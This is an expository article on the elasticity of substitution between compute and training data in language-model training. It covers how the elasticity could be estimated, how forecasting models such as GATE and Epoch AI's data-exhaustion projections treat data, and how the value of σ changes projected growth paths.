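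Those estimates show that the method can work, but they can't be transferred to AI training, because a retailer that stores fewer customer records doesn't replace them with extra passes over the rest. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain that nobody can repeat the exercise for AI developers yet because firms don't publish the information economists would ideally have: which datasets each firm trained on, how well its models performed and how much revenue they earned. They take no position on whether data enters production through a Cobb-Douglas, CES or some other function, which economists would need this information to find out.

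The prices of training data are also poorly known. Developers got most of their text from the open web without paying its owners. Microsoft paid $5,000 per title for books from the publisher HarperCollins, or about 5 cents per token for a book of 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five years, but part of the payment is credit for OpenAI's own services. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per book in a legal settlement over unauthorized copies, a price set only after it had acquired them. Buyers also can't judge a dataset without inspecting it, and inspecting it lets them copy it, so sellers limit inspection and prices reflect guesses about quality. Even with a complete list of every developer's training tokens, most of the prices needed to estimate the elasticity would therefore be missing.

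### Opposite answers from the same four firms

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ran this regression on a related pair of inputs. They estimated σ between research compute, which AI firms use for experiments, and the labor of their researchers. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, which is far more plausible if σ is above 1. Their data were thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

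Their first specification relates compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, a firm would use 28% more compute per employee if the relative price of labor rose 10%.

The second specification assumes that research depends on the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. The input is then research compute divided by training compute, which adds a term to the regression:

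ln(research compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

The same history can support both answers, depending on how the input is measured. Raw compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and firms moved heavily toward it. But the largest models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and firms kept running experiments.

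The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation. Once it cancels, the equation becomes a regression of the number of employees on relative prices and training compute, so the estimate of σ comes entirely from hiring. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed.

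The first estimate is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of 1. They also point out that adding training compute should not have changed the estimate if the first specification had been correct. Anyone running a similar regression for training data would face an equivalent choice between counting tokens and counting tokens per parameter.

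### Substitution or better methods?

Longer records from more firms would not be enough to measure σ. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) showed in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that you cannot determine both σ and the bias of technical progress, the extent to which better methods save one input more than the other, from a history of output, inputs and prices. A firm that uses more compute per token may be responding to prices, or it may have learned to get more out of each token, and its records would look the same in either case.

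The CES function makes the problem concrete. Let h be the annual growth of data-augmenting progress (methods that act like extra data) minus that of compute-augmenting progress. With all growth rates in logarithms,

growth of C/U = σ × growth of (price of data ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × h

Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and training text 2.4-fold, as in the trends described earlier, and that text becomes 40% more expensive relative to compute each year, a figure invented for illustration. If progress favors neither input, σ must be 1.5. But σ could also be 0.5 if data-augmenting progress were faster than compute-augmenting progress by a factor of 2 a year, or 2 if it were faster by a factor of 1.2. All three cases fit the same growth and price trends, but compute and data are complements if σ is 0.5 and substitutes if it is 1.5 or 2.

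Adding output records still doesn't determine σ. They bring the number of equations to two per year, but each year has two unknown rates of progress, and σ is unknown as well. There is therefore always one more unknown than there are equations, however many years the data cover.

Most economists have dealt with this by assuming that progress is neutral between inputs, as *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018) notes of the literature on σ. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* reports that, in simulated data, estimating the production function together with the equations for firms' input choices recovers both σ and the bias under some conditions. For AI training, though, the prices in those equations are missing and the form of the function is unknown.

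The elasticity is especially hard to estimate from the history of language models, because compute, data and methods all improved together. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 4.7 times as many tokens as Gopher because it had found a better way to divide its compute, not because text had become cheaper. Attributing this change to prices in a regression would produce a large estimate of σ that had nothing to do with substitution.

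A good fit to history is also weak evidence for a particular value of σ, because when inputs trend upward together, functions with other values might fit about as well. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a Cobb-Douglas function, with computing resources in place of capital, to five decades of AI progress with reasonable accuracy, but that function assumes a σ of 1.

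### An experiment that would measure it

An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping methods fixed and varying compute and data separately. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call for controlled experiments of this kind, along with studies of cases where some developers lose access to data that others keep. The experiments on repetition and regularization already provide some of this evidence, but mostly from small datasets or for only one or two methods.

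A larger version could use a compute-optimal single pass over 400 billion tokens as its reference. At 20 tokens per parameter, that means a 20-billion-parameter model and 4.8 × 10^22 operations. The experimenter would draw nested random subsets of 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 billion tokens, so that the datasets differ in size but not in quality. Training on each of the six datasets with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the reference compute would take about 9 × 10^24 operations in total, roughly 15 times what Chinchilla used.

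The rules for the runs matter as much as their size:

- Every run may use the best method from a list fixed in advance, including repetition, strong weight decay, ensembles and generated text.
- Any model that writes, rephrases or filters text must have trained only on the same subset.
- The compute for ensembles and for generating text counts toward the total.
- Each combination gets the same tuning effort, since careful tuning of only the data-poor runs would make substitution look easier than it is.

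For each dataset, the experimenter would interpolate between runs to find the least compute that reaches the reference loss. These points lie on one isoquant, so σ can be calculated from its definition without fitting a scaling law. Suppose reaching that loss took 1.1 times the reference compute with half the text, 1.6 times with a quarter and 4 times with an eighth. Between the first halving and the second, the extra compute needed per token removed would rise 10-fold and the ratio of compute to data about 2.5-fold, giving a σ of ln 2.5 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.40. The same calculation for the second and third halvings gives 0.59.

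The mild shortages would be the hardest to measure. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, 10% more compute lowers the loss at this scale by only about 0.004, so the experimenter would have to repeat these runs with different random seeds. The severe shortages would be more informative. Most of the laws fitted to repeated data put the largest possible cut in data at about 9- to 12-fold, so they predict that no run on 25 billion tokens can match the reference. The fivefold gain from regularized ensembles suggests that some might. If 16 times the compute still failed to match it, two years of fourfold annual compute growth could not make up for a sixteenfold data shortage with the listed methods.

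Repeating the whole design from a reference of 40 billion tokens would take only 1% as much compute and would show whether σ changes with scale, which matters for any extrapolation to trillions of tokens. The experimenter could also repeat the design some years later with newer methods. The shape of each isoquant would give σ at that date, and the shift between isoquants would show how much of the progress had saved data and how much had saved compute, which historical records can't show.

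## What do forecasting models assume about data?

Without a measured σ, forecasters have to assume how compute and data combine. Some models leave data out. These include *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, and the model in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. Projections of when text will run out, such as the one by Villalobos and colleagues, treat data as a cap on useful compute. So do projections of the largest feasible training run, such as Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). Zhang and Zhang put compute and data into a CES function.

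| Model | How data enters | Implied σ between compute and data | Implied supply of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Not at all | None | Always enough, at no cost |
| *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* | Not at all | None (its σ of 1 is between compute and labor) | Keeps contributing as it did in the past |
| Villalobos and colleagues, Epoch AI | As a cap | 0, after a set amount of repetition | A limited stock that grows slowly |
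| Zhang and Zhang | As an input to a CES function | 0.83 | Grows with a firm's users |

### Models without data

*GATE* simulates how AI could change the growth of the world economy. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software, with the aim of maximizing the value of consumption over time. The price of computing power is

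price = 1 ÷ (H × S)

H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform. S is software efficiency, which converts these into "effective" operations. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles S. The planner uses effective compute to train bigger models and to run more copies of them. Bigger models raise the share of work tasks that AI can do, and more copies add "digital workers." Automation increases output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

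GATE includes an elasticity of substitution between work tasks, but not between compute and data. Its default ρ of −0.65 gives a σ of about 0.61, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output. AI capabilities in the model depend only on effective compute. GATE justifies this choice with scaling laws and evidence that, after adjusting for better software, few factors predict AI progress as well as compute does.

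#### Why leaving data out means assuming it is free

Loss depends on parameters and tokens, so a model that uses only compute needs a rule for how many tokens each training run gets. The Chinchilla ratio provides one, D = √(20C/6). If developers always follow it, the loss is roughly

L = E + constant × C^(−αβ/(α + β))

with an exponent of about 0.18 under the corrected constants. Data has dropped out of the formula only because it rises in step with compute. Each tenfold increase in compute comes with about 3.2 times as much fresh text. The price formula covers only hardware and software, so this text costs nothing.

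The assumption that data keeps pace with compute is about the supply of data and implies nothing about σ. If compute and data always grow along the same path, a function with a σ of 0 and one with a σ of 5 can give identical forecasts. The forecasts differ only when data falls behind compute, which can't happen in the model.

The amount of free text can be very large. *GATE* uses a benchmark price of about $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, which works out to roughly 10^18 operations per year per dollar. Chips worth $1 trillion would perform 10^30 operations a year. A compute-optimal training run of that size needs about 1,800 trillion tokens, 3.6 times the text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate is on the indexed web. Large purchases cost more per operation, but even at three times the price, the run would need over 1,000 trillion tokens. The recommended investment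 in *GATE*'s default simulation is $25 trillion in 2025 alone.

A model's treatment of software progress can include a further, unstated assumption about data. In the model, a tenfold rise in S is equivalent to ten times the compute, which on the Chinchilla path also means 3.2 times the text. An algorithm has that effect only if it gets more out of each token as well as using fewer operations. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but they note that nobody knows how much of this comes from using data more efficiently.

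#### What Epoch AI says about the omission

The GATE paper acknowledges that leaving out data could make its automation timelines too optimistic, because a data shortage could hold back progress even when compute is abundant. According to the paper, this matters most for complex tasks that require physical experiments or real-world action, where data is especially expensive to collect. The paper suggests adding data as a complementary input in later versions, but doesn't propose a value for σ. Epoch AI's documentation for the model also cautions that the results assume AI improves only through more computation and better algorithms, and that they are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

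Under the model's default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call the model's early growth "far too aggressive to be plausible" and the 2027 figure extremely unlikely to be right. They describe three optional additions meant to moderate these results: developers who capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure how much work AI can automate, and workers who can't move to new tasks after automation. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

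None of these additions limits data. An outside reviewer, whose comments Epoch AI published, criticized the fixed relationship between human and AI work but didn't raise data either. A data term might lower the growth figures, though it is unclear by how much. Potlogea and Ho warn that modelers who keep adding bottlenecks risk forcing a model to produce the answer they want. To avoid this with data, modelers would need to choose σ from evidence on training before looking at its effect on growth.

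#### A Cobb-Douglas model with compute and labor

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* relates AI research output, Y, to computing capital, K, and the number of researchers, L:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is the total computing capacity installed in the United States, and L is the number of Americans working as computer scientists and systems analysts. The exponents come from national accounts, which show that research organizations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay. Computing capacity doubled about every two years, so K's exponent of 0.2 implies that output doubles every ten years if labor stays constant. The numbers of papers and patents did grow at about that rate.

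According to the paper, training compute already incorporates data. But ten passes over 1 trillion tokens take as much compute as one pass over 10 trillion, so a forecaster can't infer from compute alone how much unique data a developer used.

In this model, the productivity term, A, includes the effect of data. The paper assumes that A varies around a constant average, so a forecaster who extends the model assumes that data will keep contributing as it has so far. That contribution may have been substantial. Machine-learning benchmark scores have doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the model predicts. The paper's main explanation is that a growing share of computing capacity went to AI, but the datasets for language models also grew 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024.

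### Data as a cap

Projections of data exhaustion compare the text that developers will want with the text that exists. Villalobos and colleagues estimate demand in two ways and weight them equally. One method extrapolates the past growth of datasets, starting from about 10 trillion tokens. The other converts projected training compute, C, into dataset size, D, using the same formula as above, D = √(20C/6).

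The supply estimate starts with about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web. The forecast assumes that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10 to 40% of this text without losing much performance. It then multiplies the usable amount to account for repeated passes during training. Repetition experiments suggested a multiplier between 3 and 15, but the forecast caps it at 5 because larger gains would take an impractical number of epochs. For example, keeping a fifth of the text and counting it four times gives about 400 trillion tokens.

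In the median projection, demand reaches the available supply in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 operations. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter to make their models cheaper to run, this happens a year earlier. Adding text from closed platforms and private messages would raise the total stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens but delay the date by only a year and a half.

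#### What the cap implies about σ

If a forecaster treats that date as the end of useful compute growth, the model has fixed proportions with a shifted corner. With a multiplier of 5, a developer can replace up to four fifths of the text by repeating the rest, and beyond that point σ is zero. Most laws fitted to training runs on repeated data instead put the limit at a 9- to 12-fold cut in text. But demand grows so fast that even doubling the multiplier from 5 to 10 would delay the date by only about nine months. What happens after that date matters more for a forecast than the date itself.

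Villalobos and colleagues assume that progress can continue after the dataset stops growing. They calculated what would happen if developers kept making models bigger while the dataset stayed at 300 trillion tokens. Progress eventually leveled off, and the total gain was equivalent to using up to about 100 times more compute with a dataset that grew alongside it.

The Chinchilla law gives a slightly lower ceiling, equivalent to a little over 50 times the compute, with either the original or the corrected constants. Getting near that ceiling takes a lot of compute. With both exponents at 0.35, multiplying compute by 100 on a fixed dataset improves a model about as much as multiplying it by 19 while the dataset grows too. The 300 trillion tokens already include an allowance for repetition, so a developer couldn't raise the ceiling by counting the repeats again.

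#### From data to the largest training run

Epoch AI uses the same ratio of data to model size to turn a limit on data into a limit on compute. In 2024, the largest known training datasets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web had roughly 30 times as many. A developer using all of that text would also make its model 30 times bigger, so compute would rise 900-fold, to as much as 8 × 10^28 operations. If compute grew fourfold a year, reaching that level would take about five years. Epoch AI also estimates that chip production would allow a training run of about 9 × 10^29 operations by 2030. At a fixed ratio, the supply of text would therefore limit training compute to about one-eleventh of what chip production would allow.

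Counting images and video changes this conclusion. The study estimates that the internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, they add about 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and the size of the stock, the study puts the usable total between about 450 trillion and 23,000 trillion tokens, which corresponds to training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 operations. Because compute rises with the square of data, a 50-fold range in data becomes a roughly 3,000-fold range in compute.

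The high end depends on generous assumptions. In the study's illustration, the web has 6,000 trillion tokens of text, images and video, and this doubles by 2030. Developers discard 80% and train on the rest for ten epochs, giving about 20,000 trillion tokens. The illustration counts ten epochs as ten times the data, although Muennighoff and colleagues' effective-data formula would give 7.8 times. It also treats a video token as a perfect substitute for a text token. Epoch AI says there is too little research to be confident that training on images and video improves language ability.

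These estimates exclude generated text, but the study roughly calculates how much compute generating it would take. Earlier work suggested that a model reasoning step by step, using ten times the usual compute to run, matches the output of a model trained with ten times the compute. If so, generating a training set for the larger model would take about as much compute as training on it, and replacing all human text would double the total. If the extra compute rises in proportion to the text replaced, replacing half would take 1.5 times the compute. The isoquant is then a straight line, which makes compute and human text perfect substitutes. Epoch AI calls this calculation very speculative and notes that nobody had yet shown the method working for the main training phase of a leading model.

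#### Where the projections stand in 2026

The first year of the projected range has arrived, and the estimates have changed little. Villalobos and colleagues still put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expect it to be fully used between 2026 and 2032. *AI Summer, Data Winter* reports that the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, repeats this range. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page has entries from April 2026 onward about chips, data centers, spending and robots, but none gives a new estimate of the stock of text.

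Extending the 2024 trend gives datasets of about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. This is hard to check because developers often keep dataset sizes secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Google for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that data, compute, investment and energy use could all keep growing at existing rates until 2030. That conclusion is compatible with public human-written text running out in 2028 if developers can fill the gap with other media, private data or generated text.

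### Data in a CES function

Some economic models give data its own term. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does this in a takeoff model, which describes how fast AI progress could accelerate. Zhang and Zhang do it too, but they model competition between AI firms and don't forecast when AI will reach particular capabilities. In their model, each firm combines compute and "effective data" to build up what they call digital intelligence capital, which loses value as rivals improve. The supply of data grows as better AI models attract more users, whose feedback becomes new training data.

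#### Does the scaling law support σ = 0.83?

To justify treating the inputs as complements, with ρ at −0.2, Zhang and Zhang cite this scaling law:

L = E + A/C^φ + B/D^φ

The reducible part of this formula has the shape of a CES function with ρ = −φ, so Zhang and Zhang's choice corresponds to a φ of 0.2. But the Chinchilla law uses parameters where this formula uses compute, and *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* also gives it in that form. In Zhang and Zhang's version, more data always lowers the loss at a given level of compute. In the correct version, which uses parameters, more data lowers the loss only up to the compute-optimal point, and σ never rises above about 0.74, which is below the 0.83 that their choice implies.

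Part of their argument still holds after the correction. With data fixed, the loss levels off in both versions, which does imply a σ below 1 when data is very scarce. They attribute this floor to the unpredictability of text, which is E, but the floor from a fixed dataset is higher, at E + B/D^β in the Chinchilla law. Every σ below 1 produces such a floor, so its existence isn't evidence for a σ of 0.83 over 0.5 or 0.95.

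The next table compares the compute needed to offset a cut in data under their σ and under two of the fitted laws discussed earlier, starting from the compute-optimal point. The first CES column gives compute and data equal weight. The second gives compute a weight of 0.37, so compute can offset at most a tenfold cut in data, which is close to the limit in the repetition experiments.

| Data left | CES, σ = 0.83, equal weights | CES, σ = 0.83, weights adjusted | Chinchilla law, single pass | Effective-data law, with repeats |
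|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.2 | 4.3 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| A quarter | 6.9 | 52 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| An eighth | 38 | about 43,000 | no amount is enough | 3.7 |
| Largest possible cut | 32-fold | 10-fold | 7.1-fold | 9.8-fold |

With equal weights, the CES function overstates the compute needed to offset mild data shortages and allows data cuts that the fitted laws rule out. Adjusting the weights corrects the limit on how far data can be cut but worsens the overstatement, so that halving the data requires 4.3 times the compute. No choice of weights fixes both problems, because offsetting the first tokens lost takes almost no extra compute under the fitted laws but a substantial amount under a CES function.

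It is also unclear what "effective data" includes. If it includes repeated or generated text, a firm can increase it by using more compute, and σ between compute and unique data is not 0.83, even within the model itself.

The mistake doesn't undermine all of their conclusions about the industry. For example, their result that a firm's model loses value when rivals improve comes from how customers choose between models and doesn't depend on ρ. The mistake matters more for a forecaster who uses 0.83 as an estimate from scaling laws, since neither the correct law nor the training runs behind it give that number.

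## How does the elasticity change a projected growth path?

When compute grows faster than data, the elasticity σ determines how much the additional compute raises output, and for how long. If σ is below 1, output growth slows until it matches the growth of data. If σ is 1 or more, compute alone can keep raising output without limit. The difference takes years to show, so a rough value of σ is good enough for projecting a year or two ahead, but not a decade.

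### Growth as a weighted average

Take the CES function of compute and unique data again, with constant returns to scale (k = 1) and the scale factor set to 1:

Y = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × U^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rate of output:

g_Y = s × g_C + (1 − s) × g_U, with s = a × C^ρ ÷ [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × U^ρ]

Here g_Y, g_C and g_U are the growth rates of output, compute and data, and s is the weight on compute, the percentage by which 1% more compute raises output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to combine researchers and two kinds of compute into one measure of research effort. It weights each input by its share of spending, which is correct if firms minimize costs. Nobody can do that for training data yet, because most of the prices are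 missing.

The weights change as the inputs grow apart:

s ÷ (1 − s) = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (C/U)^ρ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the weight on compute falls toward zero as compute grows faster than data. Each quadrupling of C/U multiplies the left-hand side by 0.76 if σ is 0.83, and by 0.25 if σ is 0.5. If σ is 1, the weights stay constant, and if σ is above 1, the weight on compute rises toward one.

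Cunningham and colleagues give an example from software. If a program needs two processes and its total compute is the sum of what each uses, its efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, which is a CES function with a σ of 0.5. Improving only the second process speeds up the program at first, but that process's share of total compute falls toward zero, and so do the further gains.

### The ceiling

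Now hold data fixed at U and let compute grow without limit. If σ is below 1, C^ρ shrinks to zero, and output approaches

Y_max = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × U

With equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, the ceiling on output is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). It is 2 at σ = 0.5, 32 at σ = 0.83, 512 at σ = 0.9 and over 500,000 at σ = 0.95. When σ is just below 1, the ceiling may therefore be too high to matter in practice. If compute grows fourfold a year, output takes 7 years to reach half its ceiling at σ = 0.83, 16 years at 0.9 and 45 years at 0.95.

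At σ = 1, output grows at a times the growth rate of compute forever. When σ is above 1, output growth approaches the growth rate of compute, and data isn't necessary, since the function gives positive output even when data, U, is zero.

### Five years of fourfold compute growth

The next table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that compute grows fourfold a year (1,024-fold over five years), data stays fixed, and the starting weights are equal. The elasticity of 0.74 comes from the Chinchilla law, and 0.83 comes from Zhang and Zhang's calibration.

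| σ | Output after 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Ceiling | Weight on compute after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.74 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 8% |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 24 | 32 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 32 | 1,024 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 272 | about 263,000 | none | 97% |

Returns to scale of k instead of 1 raise every output figure to the power k. At Zhang and Zhang's k of 1.3, the 10.5 becomes 21 and the ceiling of 32 becomes 91.

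The row for 0.74 reproduces the Chinchilla law with both exponents near 0.35 when data is fixed and a developer trains on each token once, so that all extra compute goes into parameters. Equal weights are then the right starting point because the two terms of the loss are equal at the compute-optimal point. Doubling output means doubling both parameters and text, which takes four times the compute. An output of 5.7 would therefore take about 32 times the original compute if text grew in step, but the developer with fixed data has used 1,024 times the original compute.

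The starting weights matter as much as σ. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is 4.2 if compute starts with a weight of 25%, 32 if it starts with 50%, and 1,024 if it starts with 75%.

### When data grows too

The amount of data is unlikely to stay fixed. The table shows output after five years if compute still grows fourfold a year and data grows 10%, 2.4-fold or 3.7-fold a year. The 10% rate is the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues give for web text, 2.4-fold is their figure for past training datasets, and 3.7-fold is Epoch AI's figure for language datasets.

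| σ | Fixed data | 10% a year | 2.4-fold a year | 3.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 80 | 693 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 148 | 827 |
| 0.74 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 216 | 837 |
| 0.83 | 10.5 | 15 | 243 | 840 |
| 1 | 32 | 41 | 286 | 843 |
| 2 | 272 | 277 | 419 | 851 |

Data growth of 10% a year raises the ceiling but otherwise changes the results little. In the last column, the highest figure is 23% above the lowest, so a forecaster with the wrong σ would have done well while datasets grew at that column's rate. The same forecaster could be wrong by a large factor once developers have used most of the available text and data grows only as fast as the web.

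The third column probably overstates the shortage. A CES function with constant returns implies a data shortage whenever data grows more slowly than compute. But on the Chinchilla path, quadrupling compute requires only twice the text, so a developer whose dataset grew 2.4-fold a year would have no shortage.

### Why short forecasts can use a rough σ

At the start, output growth depends on the weights and the growth of the inputs, but not on σ. The elasticity matters only once the weights have moved. If both inputs start at 1 and x stands for ln(C/U), output is approximately

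ln(Y/U) ≈ a × x + ½ × ρ × a × (1 − a) × x²

for small x. Only the second term contains σ, and with steady growth it rises with the square of time.

With fixed data, output at σ = 0.83 is 4% higher than at σ = 0.74 after one year, 14% higher after two, 85% higher after five and 3.4 times as high after ten. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At σ = 0.83, moving from fourfold to sixfold growth raises output by 19% after one year and by 18% after ten. A forecaster looking one year ahead would therefore gain more from a better estimate of compute growth than from choosing between 0.74 and 0.83, but the choice of σ matters far more over ten years.

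### Compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress

So far the training methods have stayed the same. To include progress, let A_C and A_U be the multipliers that better methods apply to compute and data:

Y = [a × (A_C × C)^ρ + (1 − a) × (A_U × U)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The growth formula is the same, except that the growth of each multiplier is added to the growth of its input. If σ is below 1 and effective compute (A_C × C) keeps growing faster than effective data (A_U × U), the weight on compute still goes to zero, and long-run growth equals the growth of data plus the growth of A_U. Compute-augmenting progress therefore moves output closer to its ceiling without raising the ceiling, which takes data-augmenting progress.

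The difference is large even at σ = 0.83. The table adds progress to the projection with fixed data and fourfold compute growth.

| Progress | Output after 5 years | After 10 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 24 | 32 |
| A_C doubles every year | 18 | 30 | 32 |
| A_U doubles every year | 135 | about 10,700 | none |

However, if data-augmenting progress were so fast that effective data outgrew effective compute, compute would become the scarce input, and further data-augmenting progress would lose its effect. Sustained growth also needs new gains every year, because a one-time gain, such as from regularized ensembles, raises the ceiling only once.

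Some models assume such gains implicitly. Zhang and Zhang multiply their CES function by an efficiency term that grows at a constant rate. With constant returns, this is the same as letting A_C and A_U grow equally fast, so the ceiling in their model rises every year even if a firm gets no new data.

### Which kind has dominated?

The main evidence comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data can each grow over time with better methods:

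N_eff = N × exp(n × years) and D_eff = D × exp(d × years)

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. By their point estimates, nearly all of this came from better use of data, with a token becoming worth about 2.5 times as much each year and a parameter only 6% more. They also divided the improvement between pairs of models among its causes. From a 2012 network to GPT-3, better use of data accounts for 16.8% of the improvement, better use of parameters for 2.1%, and bigger models and datasets for the rest.

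Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think that data won't become a bottleneck, and they also cite several papers that expect it might. But the estimates are too uncertain to support that conclusion. In the fitted law, the rates of progress in parameter efficiency and data efficiency are each statistically indistinguishable from zero. A higher estimate of one goes with a lower estimate of the other, so the records show fairly reliably that efficiency improved, but not whether parameters or data account for it. The split also changes with the choice of fit. One alternative, which counts repeated tokens as data, implies, if taken literally, that data efficiency rose about 23-fold a year while parameter efficiency fell by 40% a year.

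For a long forecast, this division matters enormously. Suppose the text stays fixed, compute grows fourfold a year and the Chinchilla law holds with σ at 0.74. With the point estimates of Ho and colleagues, output after five years is about 257 times its starting level. If the same total progress came entirely from better use of parameters, output would be only 6.9 times its starting level, just under the ceiling of 7.2. Even the first case doesn't remove the shortage. Effective parameters grow 4.2-fold a year and effective data 2.5-fold, so data still limits long-run growth, but to a high rate. (The calculation combines two sources that don't quite agree. The exponents in Ho's own fit imply a σ of about 0.95 between parameters and data, though the paper warns against relying on them for decisions about scaling.)

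In this study, a "data-augmenting" method gets more from each token, which also saves compute because the developer can process fewer tokens. In terms of compute and data, the point estimates imply that better methods increased effective compute 2.6-fold a year and effective data 2.5-fold, so progress was nearly neutral between the two.

Some of the measured gain may not come from better learning methods. Ho and colleagues could not separate better use of data from better data. Developers who improve quality by discarding weaker documents get more from each token but have fewer tokens left, which helps little when text is scarce. In the main fit, D is the size of the dataset, no matter how many times a model trains on it. More epochs would therefore look like data-augmenting progress, even though they substitute compute for data.

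The study also cites earlier work by Erdil and Besiroglu, which found the opposite in computer vision, where most progress saved compute rather than data.

#### The dispute over the total

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question how much of the progress came from a steady flow of better methods. Ho's trend implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and they estimate from other papers that the remaining ones reduced it by less than another factor of ten.

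They explain most of the gap by two changes that save more compute at larger scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. The other was the move from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they account for a 3,360-fold gain, 88% of which, on a logarithmic scale, comes from these two changes.

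This analysis measures savings in compute without dividing them between parameters and data, so it can't confirm or refute Ho's estimate of the split. But the 3.7-fold saving it estimates from the move to Chinchilla's ratio came from using more text, which doesn't help a developer who has run out of text. The researchers put the gain that other papers report from better data selection at threefold or less, and left it out of their total because they considered the figure too uncertain.

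If much of the progress depends on scale, a forecaster also can't extend the past rate of improvement while assuming that compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues list recent estimates of total progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for training at small scale to tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. Each estimate is a single rate, but a forecaster making a long forecast with σ below 1 needs to know how much of that rate applies to data.

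### The same threshold in resource economics

Economists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether an economy with a limited stock of oil or minerals could sustain itself by building more machines. Dasgupta and Heal, Solow, and Stiglitz published the standard answers in 1974. *The Optimal Use of Exhaustible Resources under Nonconstant Returns to Scale* (Aseev, Besov and Kaniovski, 2016) is among the later works that combine these answers into one model, named after all four economists. According to Sinn (1981), Solow and Stiglitz showed that people can consume a constant amount forever, even as they use up the resource, if the elasticity σ between capital and the resource is greater than 1.

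If the elasticity is below 1, output per barrel of oil has a ceiling, for the same reason that output from a fixed dataset does. A finite stock of oil can therefore produce only a finite total output over all future time. Without technical progress, output must eventually fall toward zero, however many machines the economy builds.

At σ = 1, whether a finite stock of oil can sustain constant output forever depends on the exponents. Suppose output is proportional to K^a × R^b, where K is capital, R is the oil used each year and labor is constant. If the economy invests the same amount every year and machines don't wear out, K grows linearly. To keep output constant, oil use must then be proportional to K^(−a/b). Total oil use over all future years is finite only if a is larger than b, which means capital must matter more to production than oil does.

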